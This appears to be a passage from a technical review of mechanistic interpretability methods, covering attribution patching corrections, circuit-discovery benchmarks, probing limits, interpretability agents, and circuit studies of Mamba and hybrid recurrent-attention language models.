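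The 2021 framework already implied that, in an attention-only model, errors in this kind of estimate must come from changes in where the heads attend. With attention patterns frozen, the logits are linear in the input tokens, so a gradient predicts changes in the logits exactly.

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, repairs the estimate for queries and keys by recomputing the softmax. It calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows:

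$$\hat{I}_{\text{query}} = \sum_j \left(A_{ij}^{\text{patched}} - A_{ij}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

In the example, the method would multiply the gradient by −0.88 instead of −0.003. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

To test it, they patched every query, key, value and head output at every position in Pythia-12B, using a pair of prompts that ask which country Barcelona or Beijing is in. They then compared the true ranking of effects with the estimated one. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and for many of these the patch changed the attention weights a great deal. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

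AtP\* also addresses an error that isn't specific to attention. A component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either one can make the estimated total vanish. Kramár and colleagues recompute the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and average the magnitudes of the results. The correction mattered most for a few neurons, and less when they averaged over many prompts.

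Saturation alone doesn't make attention-specific corrections necessary, because integrated gradients can correct for it without identifying which activations are queries and keys. The method averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the two-key example, the average slope at scores of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 predicts a change of −0.89, very close to the true value. Researchers usually interpolate the model's inputs or activations rather than a single score, so real cases are more complicated.

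### The choice of units

The circuit track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, compares these methods at circuit sizes from 0.1% of a model's edges up to all of them. At each size, it measures what share of the model's logit difference the circuit reproduces. The final score averages the distance from full reproduction, so 0 is best. On the name task, some of the results were:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
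|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching can do worse than an approximation of it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for exact patching, which is slow. They add that both methods test each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. If two heads were interchangeable, each would score near zero and a ranking could discard both, whereas ACDC would keep one.

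Methods that select whole nodes do poorly partly because the benchmark counts all of a node's outgoing edges when it measures circuit size. A circuit made of nodes therefore cannot be as sparse as one made of edges.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined the same choice with ACDC on a copying task. Each sequence contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model should predict the target next. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three runs for each combination of model and word set gave 75 circuits.

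The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare words were larger. These differences alone don't show that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism. Edges found for one band also helped on the others, and in all models except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within a band also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs. Their tests did detect a real difference in small models trained to use two separate rules, one for copying and one for recalling memorised pairs.

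Their results also depended on how they tested a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections the search removed. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. When a list of heads reproduces a behaviour, much of that success may therefore come from connections that nobody has identified.

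In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while integrated gradients' circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. By contrast, integrated gradients did best on the MIB benchmark. However, MIB's published comparison doesn't include ACDC and averages over many circuit sizes, whereas these circuits are small (2.6% of the edges in one run on the largest model). Ranking edges separately can also produce disconnected pieces in small circuits, which is the reason Bayat Makou and colleagues give for preferring ACDC.

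The most direct test of how much automated search depends on the structure of attention would be to merge the heads back into whole attention layers, repeat the search and measure what is lost. None of these studies does this. Comparing edges with nodes does not answer the question, because both kinds of circuit already use heads. The Python documentation task is a small example of how coarser units can hide detail. Earlier researchers had found a head with two functions at different token positions, but Conmy and colleagues merged the positions to save computation, so it was no longer possible to distinguish the two functions in ACDC's output.

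### What a successful probe proves

Probing doesn't require looking at heads, but it provides weaker evidence. Suppose a probe reads the repeated name from the residual stream at the final "to" of the name task with 97% accuracy. If it also fits random labels with 95% accuracy, a control Belinkov describes, most of its success may come from memorising. If its accuracy on random labels is only 20%, the name is probably easy to read from the vector itself.

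A probe can pass that control even if the model does not use the information. Let $u$ be the direction that encodes the name. If a later head's query, key and value matrices all map $u$ to zero, the head behaves the same whatever the name is, but a probe that reads along $u$ can still be perfectly accurate.

A probe also can't separate properties that always occur together. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, whether a name came first or second always matched whether it came before or after "and", so probes for the two properties would have had the same labels and accuracy. Only new sentences or an intervention could show which property the model relies on.

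Like a patching sweep, probing every layer at "to" would show roughly when the name arrives, but not which heads moved it there. A researcher could probe each head's output separately, but that again uses the structure of attention. Even then, the probe would not show how a later head responds to the information, such as how the head that attends to the odd city out lowers its scores for cities that share information with the country.

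Interventions can close part of this gap. MIB's second track tests whether a model adding 17 and 25 represents the carried 1. Researchers take the supposed carry information from "30+47", where nothing is carried, and insert it into the run on "17+25". If they have found the right part of the vector, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Distributed alignment search learns directions by training on such swaps, so a direction that doesn't affect the model's output won't reduce the training loss. On two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 8B, the swaps gave the predicted answer 54% of the time on average across layers, and 65% at the best layer. For the position of the correct option in science questions, the figures were 74% and 84%.

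A high score is much better evidence that the model uses a variable than a probe's accuracy is. As with a probe, though, someone has to propose the variable. These tests also targeted the residual stream, so they don't show which heads wrote the information or which read it.

### Finding heads from the variety of their outputs

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tries to find important heads before testing any particular function. The method collects a head's outputs on many texts into a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$ and estimates how many directions they occupy:

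$$\text{effective directions} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The measure is 1 when a head's outputs lie along a single direction and 4 when they are spread evenly over four directions. Xu adds up the excess over 1 during training, so heads whose outputs are varied for a long period rank highest.

Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to retrieve a code word, and each version used different heads. The ranking identified those heads in all six versions. In one version, removing the four identified heads reduced accuracy from about 0.96 to 0.20, while removing four others from the same layer had no visible effect.

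The ranking was less useful in models of about a billion parameters, where general-purpose heads in the first two layers ranked highest. To find induction heads there, Xu screened the attention patterns of all heads for prefix matching, and writes that this screen "is what makes the procedure task-specific". The first step isn't fully independent of the task either, since it measures the heads at a position chosen for the task. Removing the selected heads abolished most of the measured induction, but this is weaker evidence in the three largest models because their accuracies on the synthetic test were only 1% to 4.8% to begin with.

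### Agents that interpret a finished circuit

ACDC leaves interpretation to people, so researchers have tried giving that step to language models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave the components of six published circuits to Claude Opus 4.1, an older model than the one Kundu later used to read weights. The model could run the logit lens, patch activations and look at attention patterns. For each component, it proposed several hypotheses, chose experiments to test them and revised its explanation, making about 14 tool calls. GPT-5 then compared the explanations with those in the original papers.

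The agent's explanations often agreed with the published ones, but the same model did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. Haklay and colleagues varied the agent's freedom but not its tools, so the comparison does not show how much the attention patterns contributed.

When asked about the name task without any data, Claude listed specific heads and their functions from memory, though it had never mentioned recognising the task while working on it. To test whether it was relying on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Both systems got much worse once the shuffled share exceeded about 70%, which shows that they used the evidence. Their stable performance at lower levels could reflect either memory or an ability to pick out the real results. Khan and colleagues' small circuits are a cleaner test in this respect.

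Agreement with published labels is also an imperfect target, because the labels can be wrong. Earlier researchers had labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Neither ACDC nor attribution patching would have revealed the error, because both score a head's importance, and this head may well matter on the name task.

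Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses the structure of attention and needs no published answers. They swap the QK circuits of two heads, then separately their OV circuits, and treat the change in the model's predictions as a distance between the heads. If two heads do the same job, the swaps should change little. By this measure, name mover 10.0 in GPT-2 small was closer to the other name movers than to the rest of the circuit. Groupings of heads can then be scored from −1 to 1 on how well they fit these distances. For the name-task heads, the published grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. Higher-scoring groupings of the GPT-2 small heads also tended to agree more with the published one, but this relation was almost absent for the name task in Pythia-160M.

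## The same task in a model without attention heads

Automated searches in transformers get much of their detail from the attention heads they search over. Mamba, a type of language model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, has no attention heads, but its layers add their outputs to a residual stream, as a transformer's do. Studying the name task in Mamba therefore gives some idea of how much generic tools can find on their own.

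### How a Mamba layer moves information

Mamba is a recurrent model. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. Each layer splits its input into many channels. A short convolution first mixes a channel's value at the current token with its values at the last few tokens. The result $x_t$ then updates the channel's state $h_t$, and the layer reads an output $y_t$ from that state:

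$$h_t = \bar{A}_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t \cdot h_t + D\,x_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of $\bar{A}_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old state the layer keeps. If an entry is 0.9 at every step, 35% of what the layer wrote ten tokens ago remains. $\bar{B}_t$ controls how the new token enters the state, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. The layer computes all three from the current input, so it can keep its state through filler words and overwrite it at an important one. A gate then scales each channel's output, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

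Information can therefore move between positions through the convolution over short distances and through the state over long ones. Neither produces an attention pattern that a researcher could read directly.

### Generic tools that carry over

Many transformer tools work on Mamba with little change. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists several earlier successes, all with techniques that don't need attention heads. Researchers had trained linear probes on Mamba models and had located and edited stored facts with a technique developed for transformers. They had also steered Mamba by adding vectors to its activations and applied the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer.

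Sparse autoencoders can also be used on models without attention heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained them on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and on a Mamba model of similar size with the same tokenizer and training data. They matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most. The average correlation was 0.74, only slightly below the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. This suggests that the two architectures represent similar things, but it doesn't show that they move information in the same way.

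### How patching led to layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, the smallest one that did well on the name task. Their prompts each contain three names. In one prompt, the first sentence says that "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren" went to the office, and the second stops just before naming the person to whom "Lauren and Isaac" give a necklace. The correct continuation is "Lucas". The model chose the right name about 96% of the time.

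They first patched the input to one layer at one position at a time, using values from a prompt with a changed name. Patching layers 0 and 39 affected the answer most. These two layers also had the largest effect when they set each layer's output to zero.

A layer can matter because it moves information between positions or because it processes each position separately. To separate these roles, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed corrupted values into a layer's convolution at every position. The state receives its input from the convolution, so this stops both from moving information specific to the original prompt between positions. They began with every layer corrupted this way, then repeatedly restored the layer that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90%.

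Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every resulting minimal set, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so its contribution usually comes from processing each position separately. This search requires knowing where a Mamba layer mixes positions, but it treats everything after that point as a single unit.

### The shift that appears only inside the layer

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then looked inside layer 39, comparing what each token added to the layer's state with the state at later positions. The contributions that persisted came from the token after each name, such as the comma after "Isaac". Either an earlier layer had already moved information about the names forward by one token, or layer 39 was doing so itself.

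They tested this by dividing the convolution into slices, one for each position it reads from, and patching each slice separately. At the token after a name, the slice for the current token would matter if an earlier layer had done the shifting, and the slice for the previous token would matter if layer 39 did it. The results suggested that layer 39 did the shifting.

Slicing the convolution is a Mamba-specific step, comparable to patching a head's queries separately from its values. A patching sweep over the residual stream could hardly have revealed the shift, because the shifted copy exists only inside layer 39. Further patching showed that the layer writes task-relevant information only at the last position, so a sweep would show the name at its own position before the layer and the answer at the last position after it.

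Knowing about the shift also let the researchers choose where to edit. They averaged layer 39's state input at the token after each name, using 50 to 100 examples for each combination of name and position in the sentence. When they subtracted the average for the current name and added the average for another, the model's answer changed as intended more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the layer represents names as directions that can be added and subtracted.

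The averages could be swapped among the first three names in the sentence, but much less successfully with those for the fourth and fifth, which repeat earlier names. The convolution in this model reaches back only two tokens, probably because of a bug in the training code. The surrounding words are not enough for it to distinguish "and Lauren" in the first sentence from "and Isaac" in the second, so an earlier layer must have marked the repeated names.

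Automated search gave consistent results. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used attribution patching with integrated gradients to find the smallest set of edges between layers that kept accuracy at 85%. They then ran ACDC on that circuit with separate edges for the convolution slices, the state and the gate's input. The pruned circuit reached 88% accuracy on new sentences and reproduced the one-token shift. But ACDC could find the shift only because the researchers had already defined the slices as separate units.

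### What the two accounts explain

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that their work is initial evidence that circuit tools "work well for the Mamba architecture". They also acknowledge that automated methods mostly "do not yet assign interpretations to nodes". Comparing their results with the GPT-2 small circuit shows where interpretation is still missing:

| Question | GPT-2 small | Mamba, 370 million parameters |
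|---|---|---|
| Which component matters? | 26 heads in several classes | Mainly layer 39, with roles for layers 0 and 15 |
| Where does its information come from? | Name movers attend to the correct name | Layer 39's state receives each name one token late |
| What does it write? | Name movers copy the name they attend to | Information about the answer, at the last position |
| Why this name and not another? | Earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name | Unknown, though repeated names have a different representation |

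The Mamba account answers the first question well and the second fairly well. Editing the names partly answers the third, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso leave open how later layers turn layer 39's output into a prediction. For the fourth, they plotted the step size, which controls how strongly each token changes the state, but did not find the plots very informative.

Attention is unlikely to account for the whole difference. The Mamba model is larger, has four times as many layers, and learned from different text. Its task has three names and four templates, while the GPT-2 study used two names and 15 templates. The Mamba study was also a smaller effort, a two-author workshop paper, while the GPT-2 researchers could build on earlier work on attention heads, and later papers refined their circuit. More work on Mamba might fill in the last row of the table without a new kind of tool.

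### Rewriting the state as attention

Researchers have also tried to give Mamba something like an attention pattern. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start from the update rule for the state and substitute it into itself until only the inputs remain. For one channel, leaving out the direct term $D\,x_t$, this gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} \bar{A}_k\right) \bar{B}_j$$

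The number $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ measures how much the input at position $j$ contributes to the output at position $i$, as an attention weight does. $C_i$ acts like a query and $\bar{B}_j$ like a key. The product between them has no counterpart in an ordinary attention score, because it depends on every token after $j$.

For example, take a state with a single number and set $C_i$ and $\bar{B}_j$ to 1 throughout. If the survival factor is 0.5 at the second token and 0.9 at the third, the first token has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in the third output and the second has a weight of 0.9. If the factor at the second token falls to 0.1, the first token's weight drops to 0.09 and the second's stays at 0.9. A softmax would have raised the second token's share, but Mamba doesn't normalize its weights to sum to 1, and they can be negative.

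Researchers could in principle split the match between $C_i$ and $\bar{B}_j$ into pairs of features, as Kamath and colleagues did for attention scores. But they would also have to explain the survival factors, which can erase a token's contribution even when the match is strong.

A small vision model based on Mamba also has far more matrices to read than a comparable vision transformer. Each layer has 384 channels, each with its own matrix, while the transformer has three heads per layer. The channels share the same $C_i$ and much of $\bar{B}_j$, so their matrices follow a common pattern, and Ali and colleagues average them to produce explanations. They tested these explanations mainly on images, checking whether the matrices highlighted the main object. The raw matrices classified 67.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 59.7% for the transformer's attention weights. With a more elaborate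 gradient-based method, the transformer scored higher, 79.3% to 74.7%. These tests show that the matrices help locate relevant input, but they don't show what the layer does with it.

Ali and colleagues' matrix covers the state but leaves out the convolution and the gate, which *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) later added. In the name task, layer 39 shifts names before they enter its state, so a matrix for the state alone would probably give weight to the comma after "Isaac". A reader might wrongly conclude that the model relies on punctuation.

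### Induction that layer-level patching missed

A study of induction provides the most direct evidence that the choice of units can change the conclusion. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right continuation is 3. They corrupted the first "C" (the key) and restored the residual stream between the first and second layers, at one position at a time. With 32 pairs in each sequence, the largest models gave the correct answer these probabilities:

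| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

In the transformer, the position of "3" held information about "C" after the first layer, as induction requires. In Mamba, that information went directly to the final "C", so Mamba seemed to retrieve the answer in one step, without induction.

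Arora and colleagues then patched the output of the convolution inside each layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the first layer's convolution had moved the information about "C" to the next key, "F". The convolution's window also covers "3", so the layer can store "C" and "3" as a pair and retrieve it later. They conclude that Mamba does perform induction, with both steps inside one layer. This conclusion relies on a broad definition of induction, because the layer stores the pair at the next key rather than at the value.

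They also varied the convolution's width. Mamba failed when the convolution covered only the current token and learned the task once it also covered the previous one. Olsson and colleagues had similarly made one-layer transformers capable of induction by mixing each attention key with the previous one. Mamba did not need the convolution for a second task, in which keys and values could be any distance apart. Without the convolution, it learned a two-layer mechanism much like a transformer's, which layer-level patching detected.

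These are small models trained on artificial sequences, but *Towards Universality* reports a similar shift in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text. In that model, the convolution often writes a token's information into the state one position later, which the paper calls the "off-by-one" motif.

The evidence for other recurrent models is coarser. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), removing the 5–10% of channels with the highest attribution scores reduced copying-like recall more than removing random channels did. The paper calls these channels "functionally analogous" to induction heads but does not claim they are equivalent. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba's states are similar at matching positions in repeated text. This is weaker evidence, since two states could be similar merely because the model has just read the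 same words.

### Retrieval in larger recurrent and hybrid models

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) reports a mechanism shared by transformers and recurrent models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, "gather" heads condense each option into its last token, and "aggregate" heads then pick out the relevant summary. In recurrent models, the "heads" are channels or groups of channels. The researchers located them with a fairly generic procedure, removing layers and then individual heads. In a shortened version of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, removing one such head lowered accuracy from 66% to 25%, the level of random guessing.

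Bick and colleagues used the implicit attention matrices to test what the heads do. They allowed gather heads to move information only within an option, and aggregate heads to read only the summaries. Accuracy stayed the same in Llama and in two recurrent models, but the recurrent models had more spread-out patterns and needed more heads. One aggregate head was enough for 98% of the shortened Llama's score, while a Mamba model needed four channels to reach 86%.

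Hybrid models, which combine recurrent layers with some attention, seem to rely mostly on attention for retrieval. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that retrieval is near-perfect when only 15% of the attention heads are left and fails when none are, and concludes that the recurrent layers do not contribute. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports that 11 of 20 attention heads in a hybrid built from a transformer were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of 492 recurrent heads.

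In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two hybrid models read a text, then kept only one kind of memory at a time. With only the stored keys and values, the models retained 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items. With only the recurrent state, accuracy fell to zero, but the models still mostly answered in the language requested in the text. Discarding a memory puts a model in an unusual condition, so the researchers also combined the attention memory of one text with the recurrent state of another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first text and the language came from the second.

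*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) found a larger role for recurrence. The models were given a story in which a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, and had to output the ball's location. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token into a second story, in which Alice is in the garden and Bob's location appears on the line where Alice's had been. The model should output "office" if the copied vector already held the answer, Bob's location if it pointed to a line in the text, and "garden" if it held "Alice".

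The vector acted mainly as "Alice" before a late attention layer and mainly as the answer after it. The experiment patches whole vectors, so it worked on all twelve models, with and without recurrent layers. A probe could still read "Alice" from the vector after that layer, even in hybrids where this information no longer helped the model find her location.

Identifying the responsible parts again required examining smaller units of the model. Kale and colleagues patched the outputs of individual recurrent layers and showed that these layers carry "Alice" forward to the attention layer. They then changed the facts stored in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, without changing the query those layers used to retrieve them. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the newly stored location by 1.3 to 2.7.

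That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but it conflicts with Afendulev and colleagues' experiments less than it first appears to. The two groups mostly tested different models, and changing the stored facts usually shifted the odds without changing the model's top answer, an effect that a test counting only correct answers would miss.
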